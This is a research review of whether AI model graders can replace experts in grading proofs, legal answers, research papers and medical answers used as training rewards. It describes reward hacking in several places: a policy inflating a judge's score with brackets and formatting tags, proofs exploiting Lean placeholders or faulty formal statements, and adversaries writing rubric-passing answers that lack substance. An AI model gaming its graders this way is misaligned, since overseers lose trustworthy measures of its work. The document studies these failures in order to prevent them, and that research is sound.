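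The mathematicians also found that several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it. These proofs could be correct and still be unacceptable as mathematical work, and a grader that checks only correctness would miss the uncited borrowing.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referees' reports into a test for model graders. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors and every proof on which the referees disagreed, leaving 24 errors that experts had found in 16 proofs. A grader earns credit for locating these errors, which is a stronger test than guessing whether a proof is correct.

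By October 2026 the systems had improved considerably. In the third round, First Proof (2026) had 30 reviewers assess five systems on ten problems. The best, ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models and has them check one another's work, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for $36. The remaining systems solved four, three and none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

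A wrong proof could now receive a negative mark, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this includes the burden of reading an incorrect proof in the evaluation. Anthropic's system declined five of the ten problems. Rewards that give zero for both a blank answer and a wrong proof encourage a policy to bluff. A negative mark removes that incentive only if the grader can recognise the wrong proof.

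The third round weakens the case that only a specialist can tell whether a leading system's proof is right. The systems now get most of these problems right, and ProofCouncil, with its internal checking, did better than Astra alone. But specialist reviewers still found that three of Astra's ten solutions fell short on correctness and that only four had adequate citations.

### Training on a proof grader's marks

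Developers already use model graders' scores for proofs as training rewards. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model to write olympiad proofs this way. Its developers compared grader models, instructions and reasoning budgets because the grader had to agree with human marks and respond quickly enough not to hold up training. The need for speed can rule out the slow, repeated checks that make graders more accurate.

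*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how such training can fail, using school-level word problems and a very small judge. The judge's score rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to raise the score by adding unnecessary brackets and web-formatting tags. The experimenters could see the failure because the problems had known numerical answers. Proofs usually have no answer key, so somebody has to read a sample of them during training to catch such failures.

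### Can a proof checker replace the judge?

Mathematicians can also use a *proof assistant* such as Lean, an option most fields lack. A person or a model writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Interest in such tools predates language models. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that after years of review, referees could not certify Thomas Hales's proof about packing spheres, so he looked for a way to have a computer check it.

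Lean would reject the spike proof at step 2, because step 1 doesn't establish the single bound that the theorem needs. Confident prose wouldn't change that result, so this kind of checking eliminates false credit for an invalid step.

The method also works at research level. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a system combining a language model with Lean resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdict as a training reward for single steps as well as complete proofs.

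Even this grader needs engineers to protect it against cheating. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems graded without a model judge, rejects submissions that use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or add extra axioms. It accepts a solution only if two independent checkers accept it.

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and somebody has to make sure that the statement matches the question. Suppose the person who translates the spike claim adds the condition that one number $M$ bounds every $f_n$. Lean then correctly accepts the three-step proof, but the proof establishes a different, well-known theorem. The slip can be as small as writing "there is an $M$ such that for every $n$" instead of "for every $n$ there is an $M$". Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from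 a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

A mathematician needs to review a problem's statement only once, and the training reward then works for any number of attempts at the problem. But if the statement is wrong, every proof that exploits the mistake gets full reward. *OpenFrontiers* partly guards against this by freezing a problem for review when a submission proves the opposite of the expected answer. This doesn't catch a faulty statement that has the same answer as the correct one but is easier to prove.

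In October 2026, OpenAI published proofs for 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. They noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. All three withdrawn results lacked Lean proofs, according to the newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI*. This is some evidence that formal checking helps, though three cases are few and errors in a formal statement may take longer to find.

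A correct formal proof can also be of a result that was already known, since Lean does not check whether a theorem is new. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of those problems, called the claim a misrepresentation because the model had found existing papers that he did not know about.

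## What do lawyers and researchers check that a grader does not?

A legal answer can fail in the same way as the spike proof, by relying on a real rule whose conditions the case doesn't meet. The wording doesn't reveal the mistake, so a checker has to know the court, the parties, the date, and the exceptions to the rule. Law also has no equivalent of Lean. A database can confirm that a case exists, but a lawyer or a model still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

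### How a legal answer goes wrong

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose checking each important claim together with its cited source and the circumstances of the case. A claim passes only if the source exists, supports the claim, applies in the jurisdiction (the state, country or court system whose law governs the case), is current, and has as much authority as the answer gives it. The table covers several of their categories, mostly with invented examples.

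| What is wrong | Example | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The answer tells a tenant in Texas that the landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, which is California's limit | Which state's law applies |
| Date | The answer treats *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current test for abortion laws | That the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022 |
| Status of the source | The answer quotes a judge's dissent as the court's ruling | Which part of the decision binds other courts |
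| Stage of the case | The answer tells a plaintiff facing summary judgment that the court must accept the complaint as true | That this rule belongs to an earlier stage, and that evidence now counts |
| Support | The answer cites a real case for a point the case never makes | What the case says |

Their main example shows how a rubric can miss such errors. A person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for appealing is 30 days. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. If a rubric gives eight points for an answer that "cites relevant authority", and the judge checks only that the rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines, an answer that wrongly relies on the 30-day rule would still earn those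 points.

| Answer | Points | Correct for this person? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | 8 | No |
| 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | 8 | Right deadline, wrong source |
| 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | 8 | Yes |
| "Deadlines vary, so ask a lawyer soon" | 0 | Harmless but not much help |

On day 35, someone who had read the first answer might give up an appeal that they still had 25 days to file. Training on this criterion would teach a policy to cite rules without teaching it to cite the right ones. A lawyer would call the eight points in the first row false credit, because a rule that doesn't govern the case isn't relevant to it. A model judge that takes "relevant" to mean "on the same topic" would award them, and the criterion doesn't specify which meaning applies.

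A better criterion would be "Says that the deadline is 60 days because a federal agency is a party, and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B)." A grader with no legal knowledge could apply it. But if the opponent were a private company, the first answer would be correct and the new criterion would penalise it. So the rubric needs someone who can see which fact in the question determines the deadline.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scheme on 18 answers to six questions. They wrote the answers themselves and made the careless ones cite a real source on the right topic, so the exercise can't show how often models make these mistakes. Partial support, where a source backs the general rule but not the advice built on it, was common. Broad refusals also did badly, because they withheld information that the law supported.

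### Unsupported citations

The best-known failures of legal AI are invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing fictitious cases from ChatGPT. A lookup in a case database catches that error. Invented citations are harder to catch in medicine, where the model judge that tried to spot invented studies also rejected real ones. In law, a real case that doesn't support the claim it is cited for is harder to catch than an invented one.

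Specialist software has this problem too. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions to legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The LexisNexis product was the most accurate, with 65% of answers correct. In a query before the main test, it applied the standard from *Casey* two years after the Supreme Court overruled the case. The companies may have improved these products since 2024.

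A training judge would have to catch such citations itself. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can do so, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, some of which were deliberately altered. The easy alterations substituted an unrelated case. The hard ones kept the case but changed the page number, so that the citation led to a different passage of the same decision. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and answered yes or no to whether the citation supported the point.

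The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases but far fewer of the wrong pages. These are the hard-version results for four of them, with the share of good citations that each one wrongly rejected:

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: good citations rejected | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
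| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

Suppose a brief has 50 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates in the first row, the model would catch about four of the five and also reject six or seven of the 45 good ones. A reward based on its verdicts would discourage bad citations but also penalize about one good citation in seven.

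The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In one case, a sentence quoted a decision as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that wasn't there. About two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted came with an explanation of this sort. Instructions to check the page itself made every model catch a larger share of the wrong pages, but also reject more good citations.

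Some of this work doesn't need a lawyer. Most of the hard examples contained a direct quotation, and when GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of these, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A text search would find most of those errors. It can't help when the sentence paraphrases the case, because someone has to decide whether the passage means what the sentence claims.

Verma's labels also contain some noise. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may support the point. But the task was easier than the one a rubric judge usually faces. The judge in the medical training runs saw the question, the answer and the criteria, but no sources. Without the cited page, a judge checking a legal citation could only guess from the name of the case.

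### PRBench and the limits of agreement

Rubrics can make up for some of this by naming the right sources in advance. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, Scale AI, 2025) is the largest public set of such rubrics for law and finance, with 500 legal tasks, 600 financial tasks and 19,356 criteria. Its 182 contributors based the tasks on their own work and on questions from clients. Those who wrote the legal tasks all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed each task, and a program checked that the criteria followed the design rules, which required each criterion to cover one point and contain everything needed to judge it.

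One sample task comes from a lawyer in New Hampshire whose client recorded a police officer and now faces a wiretapping charge. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in the state's federal circuit, and another 10 for stating the right to record police in public, subject to reasonable limits. It also treats any mention of *State v. Gerring* as a fault. These criteria are much more specific than "cites relevant authority", and a grader can apply them by looking for names and statements. But a lawyer writing a rubric can list only the wrong citations that come to mind. If a later decision replaced *Glik*, the first criterion would also be out of date, and the grader would still award the points.

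To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had several models and two experts mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which two markers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two markers agree on 80% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The models o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had average kappas of 0.603 and 0.605 with the experts, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535.

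On this measure a model can replace the second expert. But the comparison covers only whether an answer meets a criterion, and professionals had already put the law into the criteria. It can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because every marker works from the same list. A separate group of experts reviewed the criteria and found 93.9% of them accurate, relevant and well constructed, but they weren't looking for missing ones. The answers also came from models that had not trained against the judge, so the figures may not hold during training.

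### Model judges and lawyers marking essays

A language model needs more legal skill to grade a whole essay than to check off points. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, along with the professors' reference answers. Three language models compare each essay with the reference answer, following instructions that two authors with doctoral-level legal training refined by trial and error. The essay receives the lowest of the three grades, which limits the effect of one model grading too generously.

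Three legal experts then marked 50 answers from 0 to 10 without seeing each other's marks. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average. For each expert, Fan and colleagues compared that expert's mark and the judge's mark with the average of the other two experts. The judge was closer to that average on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for a single marker when it has a professor's answer to work from. However, a marker can also do well on this test by marking steadily, since individual experts sometimes give an unusually high or low mark. The largest gaps between models and people occurred where the experts disagreed with each other.

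In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays, using the same official grading rules and model answers. The examiners and models largely agreed on ten essays. The other five answered a question about whether a company is bound by its director's act. The correct conclusion depends on Section 1023/1 of the Thai code, an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Some candidates reached that conclusion but cited only Section 1023, which contains the general rule.

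The grading rules don't cover essays that reach the correct conclusion but omit the decisive section. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the generous range, three fell in between, and one came closer to the strict examiner but didn't consistently match that examiner's marks. If the strict reading is right, a policy trained on one of the 22 generous judges could earn at least half the points without finding the rule that decides the case.

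The usual way of choosing a judge would hide this problem. *PLawBench* (2026), for example, compared the scores of three candidate models with those of legal experts and adopted the model that came closest overall. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this procedure favours the majority reading, since a model that shared the minority's view would agree less with the panel and not be chosen. Their evidence comes from one exam question, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

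Other comparisons suggest that agreement depends on how much legal knowledge the model judge needs. *LexPilot* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with two legal experts on 92.7% of 300 items, while the experts agreed with each other on 95.3%, but some of the tasks were narrow, such as identifying which verdict an answer predicts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge that was given the official answer to each question agreed with two of the paper's authors 88.3% of the time and wrongly passed only 0.9% of the answers. The two authors also had the official answers, so they didn't need specialist legal training.

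In *AppellateGen* (2026), a model judge agreed with four legal experts less on the application of the law than on the verdict. Its scores for model-written appeal judgments correlated with theirs at 0.63 for the application of the law and 0.77 for the verdict. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed whether extracted passages justified a decision of the European Court of Human Rights. They reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert and often disagreed with each other about the same document, though the test had only 30 documents.

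The legal evidence is thinner than the medical evidence because nobody seems to have planted single errors in thousands of legal answers and measured the effect on a rubric score, as Farrow and colleagues did in medicine. Verma's experiment comes closest, but it tests a single yes-or-no judgment about a citation. Also, nobody seems to have trained a policy on legal rubrics and had lawyers read the results. Studies of agreement can't fill the gap, because they describe ordinary answers and provide little evidence about the unusual ones that training would favour.

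### What a specialist checks in research

Research poses the opposite difficulty from law because a new result has no official answer. For example, a hypothetical paper claims that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 71% to 74%. A specialist wants to know whether the idea is new, the *baseline* (the existing method used for comparison) was tested fairly, the analysis is sound, and the conclusion follows. A grader can miss a flaw in the paper even when its rubric covers all four points.

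| Question | Criterion a rubric might contain | How a paper could meet it and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result new? | Discusses related work | It cites 40 papers but misses one that tried the same method under another name |
| Was the baseline fair? | Compares with an existing method | The team tried 200 settings for its own method and one for the old method |
| Is the analysis sound? | Reports a significance test | The team ran 20 tests and reported the one that worked |
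| Does the conclusion follow? | States the limitations | The title refers to all language models, but the experiment used one small one |

Someone trained in statistics could find the third fault from the team's records without knowing the field. Finding the first two depends much more on experience, because a reader has to know what others have published and how much adjustment the old method normally needs.

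*PaperBench* (2025) avoids the question of novelty by having AI agents replicate published AI papers, whose results are already known. Two research engineers drafted the rubrics, and one of each paper's original authors then checked the draft, often over several rounds. Each rubric, with its notes clarifying the paper, took many tens of hours. The judge marks each of the smallest requirements separately, using the paper's text and the relevant files. An original author is the ideal person to say what a faithful replication requires, and the judge then compares the work with those requirements.

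Other benchmarks cover more open-ended work. *ProfBench* (2025) contains 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, with 7,347 human-written pairs of answers and criteria. It attributes the small size of such sets to the time each task takes and the difficulty of recruiting suitable professionals. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) contains more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for systems that search the web and write long reports. The set took over 2,800 hours of human work to build. Even leading systems from Google and OpenAI met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed context that the question only implied or reasoned poorly about what they had found. These results do not show how many faults the criteria themselves miss.

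Developers already use rubrics as rewards for research tasks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes training models to write research plans, and its instructions to the model address several of the faults described earlier. When the model can see the rubric, it must not mention the rubric items. It must explain how and why it will take each step, avoid praising its own plan, and not claim to have run any experiments. A careful layperson could spot violations of these rules. The instructions also ask the plan to account for all *confounders*, other factors that could explain the result. Only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a plan names the right confounders, and a plan contains no results that might reveal an omission.

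### When the authors of the question marked the answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had specialists review complete research papers written by AI agents. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper, who had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the agents' paper as if for the conference.

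The reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about how to detect when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables have changed in character. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and recognised that the results repeated one earlier paper and covered only a fraction of another. The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular.

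The agents handled the engineering without help, impressed both reviewers with their literature reviews, and began with ideas similar to the researchers' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests and spent the remaining time making negative results more thorough. A rubric that rewarded robustness checks, reproducible code and stated limitations would probably have given such papers a good score. The specialist reviewers of AI-written proofs found a similar pattern.

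The experiment is limited evidence about agents. It covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the team has not yet tested newer models. Some team members are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they disclose.

The experiment provides less evidence about graders, and some of that evidence favours them. The agents had to submit drafts to a model acting as a conference reviewer and to outside AI reviewing tools. The model reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the specialists. Its final review of the table paper included the objection that negative results on six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage, which is essentially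 Nguyen's complaint. So a model could find the most serious error without an expert's help.

The model reviewer differed from the specialists mainly in emphasis. It listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and fixing small points. It was also more lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the specialists rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. If that tool had supplied the training reward, training would have reinforced drafts of that quality.

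Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate. The agents also weren't being trained on the reviewers' scores, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get better scores. Testing the reviewers would require good papers as well as bad ones, and the researchers' own papers on the same two questions would be an obvious first choice.

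## Can stronger judges and automated adversaries replace the expert?

The case for replacing the expert is that models can both assign the rewards and check the grader. The AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues found the worst fault in a research paper without a specialist's help. A leading model was trained on more medical and legal text than any practitioner has read, and it can check answers all day at little cost. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 512 answers per step for 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. A physician who spent five minutes on each would need 12,800 hours, more than six working years. A model therefore has to assign the rewards, and the expert can at most check the grader.

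### How closely do model judges match clinicians?

Model judges agree closely with human graders in some studies. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators gave the same verdict on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items, or 95.4%. The review *Artificial Authority* concludes that model judges can often match or exceed the average agreement between clinicians, mainly when the criteria describe observable features of the answer.

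Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, compared 49 studies and found that agreement was lower on less structured tasks:

| Task | Range of agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Semi-structured assessment | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The studies used different measures of agreement, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. Model judges have low agreement with doctors in the bottom row, but doctors agree with each other about as little. On HealthBench, the macro-F1 between models and physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and between physicians from 0.569 to 0.730. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a jury of models scored 0.47 on a measure of consistency between raters, and clinicians scored 0.43. If a doctor agrees with a model as often as with another doctor,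 it isn't clear that paying for a second doctor would give a better verdict.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that openly available models marking German clinical text disagreed with the experts most where the experts were unanimous. This contradicts the defence's assumption that models and clinicians disagree about the cases that clinicians also find hard. Replacing the expert panel with a model judge changed 57.2% of the ratings, and 10% of the errors that clinicians had flagged as major or critical went undetected. More detailed marking rules, the usual remedy, made agreement worse for most of the models. Stronger commercial models might do better.

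Model judges can also be unreliable at ranking systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and leading models compared the same answers to clinicians' questions. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ordered the other systems differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.067, no better than chance, for a jury of several models. Agreement can also depend on the criterion, as it did for the German texts. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, argue that automated judging still needs physicians' reference ratings and a separate check of the judge on each criterion.

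Agreement was weaker in older results. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers to 25 requests in their own field. The model judge made the same overall choice as the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the kappas would be roughly 0.36 and 0.28. These figures are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones.

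Much of the newer evidence rests on very few experts. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human validators, and the other 36 had a median of three. A few were far larger, such as MedHELM with 49 clinicians and HealthBench with 262 physicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports moderate to strong agreement in many settings but still recommends that model judges complement clinicians, not replace them.

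### What an agreement figure leaves out

Suppose physicians mark 800 of 1,000 criteria as met. A judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time but misses all 200 failures, which a training reward needs to catch. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore checked five judges separately on the criteria that physicians had marked as met and as not met. Across 6,853 physician verdicts, the largest open models too often marked unmet criteria as met. GPT-5 made the opposite error and credited nearly 19 points too few.

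Agreement on rubric items also measures reading more than medical knowledge. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians and two models marked the same answers against rubrics. On 82,500 decisions, GPT-5.1 with strict instructions had an average macro-F1 of 0.759 with the physicians, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had 0.777. GPT-5.1 almost certainly knows more medicine, but the criteria already contained the medical knowledge, just as PRBench's criteria contained the legal knowledge.

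Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 10% of answers, a majority of them errs on 2.8%. If all three learned the same false belief from similar training data, the majority still errs on 10%, and their unanimity looks like confirmation. Li and colleagues point out that when a judge comes from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, agreement between the two could reflect either an accurate verdict or shared ignorance. Of the 49 studies, 27 relied on GPT models alone. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested how models handle questions that lack important facts. On a sample of 50, all four model judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician did.

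Even a perfectly measured agreement figure describes only the answers in the sample. A judge might be right about every answer except one kind, which it gets wrong half the time. If that kind makes up 10% of ordinary answers, the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time. If training, which favours answers the judge overrates, raises that share to 80%, agreement falls to 60%, although the judge hasn't changed.

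*Rubric Dropout* reports the same divergence between judges that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the gap between scores from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grew from 29 points to as much as 44 during training. An agreement test before training would have measured only the 29-point gap.

### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

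A developer can look for the bad answers first. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, describe a system that does this without human-written training tasks. A model called the proposer retrieves passages from medical reference works and uses them to write a clinician's request and a short rubric. The system then tests the rubric:

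1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an *exploit*, an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. It must leave out every fact that it would have to know or work out, and it must not invent any.
2. The same model writes an honest answer from the request alone, without seeing the rubric.
3. The judge scores both answers. The rubric passes only if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, on a scale where full marks are 1.
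4. If the rubric fails, a model rewrites the request and the rubric together. The system tests the new version with a fresh exploit and a fresh honest answer, and adopts it only if the exploit's lead has shrunk.
5. After at most two rounds of repair, the task enters training, even if the exploit still wins.

The system keeps checking during training, using the policy's own answers. A referee model ranks them without seeing the rubric. If the answer with the highest reward ranks below one that scored at least 0.15 less, another model proposes new criteria, and the judge applies each one to both answers. The system keeps a negative criterion only if the high-scoring answer meets it and the one ranked above it doesn't. It keeps a positive criterion only if the reverse is true.

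One task asked for a teaching summary on injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone in adolescents. The original rubric gave points for mentioning the clinical significance of a missed backward displacement. An answer full of broad statements scored 1.00, while a better answer scored 0.47. The repair added a criterion that required answers to state that roughly 30% of backward dislocations compress structures in the chest. This criterion was worth 6 of the rubric's 19 positive points, so it reduced the broad answer's lead of 0.53 by 6/19, or 0.32.

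### How much did the attacks help?

In the first test, nearly 99% of the generated tasks were hackable. This is partly due to the test's design, which shows the rubric to the adversary but not to the writer of the honest answer. Most rubrics had only two to four positive criteria, so an honest answer that overlooked one could lose a third of the marks. But the exploits contained almost no medical content, and a sound rubric would have given them very few marks.

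Repair reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the main run with a 9-billion-parameter policy, the exploit's average lead on the repaired tasks fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer came out ahead on 33% of those tasks, up from 0.1%, but only 22% of them reached the 0.20 margin. When the adversary attacked rubrics that the system had repaired once during training, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

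Training on the repaired tasks raised scores on HealthBench Professional. The 9-billion-parameter policy scored 53.3, compared with 42.4 for the same model trained on generated tasks without repairs, a gain of 10.9 points. The 27-billion-parameter policy scored 51.6 against 39.2, a gain of 12.4. When GPT-5.4, the benchmark's official judge, regraded the same answers, the gains were 11.6 and 11.3. The larger policy also improved by 6.6 points on a hard set of PRBench's legal and financial tasks, although it had trained only on medical ones, compared with 1.2 points for the policy trained without repairs.

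The adversary accounts for only part of the smaller policy's total gain. The system also uses training results to rewrite the proposer's instructions, and that step without the adversary raised the policy's score from 42.4 to 50.6. Adding the adversary raised it another 2.7 points. The team did not separate the two effects for the larger policy.

The gains were also uneven. For the smaller policy, the score on writing tasks such as discharge summaries rose from 19.9 to 59.0, while consultation and research tasks gained half a point each. Dai and colleagues explain that a discharge summary has a fixed form, and a generated rubric tends to reward that form. The adversary is well suited to finding this fault because its exploits are answers that have the right form but lack substance.

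HealthBench Professional is a poor test for near-miss answers, however. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers to its questions, the original and altered answers tied in 89.2% of pairs. A policy could gain ten points on this benchmark and still give more wrong doses than before.

### What the loop found in its own rubrics

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases from training runs aimed at the benchmarks HealthBench Professional, PRBench and ProfBench. Each case is a pair of the policy's answers in which the one with the higher rubric score lost the referee's comparison.

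| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion penalised wrong content | 33% | A business report treats the whole market as one firm's revenue and outscores a better report, 0.68 to 0.32 |
| The wording was loose | 29% | Two equivalent medical notes score 1.00 and 0.68 because one uses a synonym |
| Nothing, because the referee's choice wasn't better | 17% | Two legal answers rely on the same invented statute |
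| A criterion was wrong, outdated or arbitrary | 14% | A criterion requires a tax rate that no longer applied on the date in question |
| The rubric rewarded invented evidence | 6% | Made-up studies score 0.69, and an honest answer that no trials exist scores 0.14 |
| No criterion covered required content | 1% | A correct but minimal answer gets full marks |

Rubric gaps are the largest category, which agrees with what Mahmoud and colleagues found about rubrics that reward inclusion far more than they penalise errors. The first two rows make up 62% of the cases. A strong model found these faults without an expert, by comparing answers, which is good evidence for automation.

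The labels have weaknesses. A GPT-5.5 model assigned every case to one of the categories that other models had drawn up after reading 480 cases. The paper describes no check by clinicians or lawyers. A related model, GPT-5.5-Chat, was the judge in the main training runs, so a false claim that both models judge to be true would not appear in the table.

In these 17% of cases, the referee directed the loop to fix a fault that didn't exist. According to Dai and colleagues, the referee tends to prefer longer or tidier answers and can't verify statutes, thresholds or arithmetic. In one tax case it preferred an answer that used a wrong threshold from a web page over one that calculated the figures correctly. A repair based on that preference would have penalised the correct answer.

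### An attacker that can plant errors

The adversary in Dai and colleagues' system may not state false facts, so it can't write near-miss answers on purpose. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Its attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric and names a defect in that answer. An attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and seriously lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived. The attacks and repairs continue for up to seven rounds.

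In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. Finding this flaw did not take a geographer, and the same method should work for a drug dose that every strong model knows.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was already known to be better, and counted how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score. Over nine sets of pairs, the rubrics averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the system still wrote answers and revised rubrics but no longer tried to exploit them, the average fell to 72.8%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

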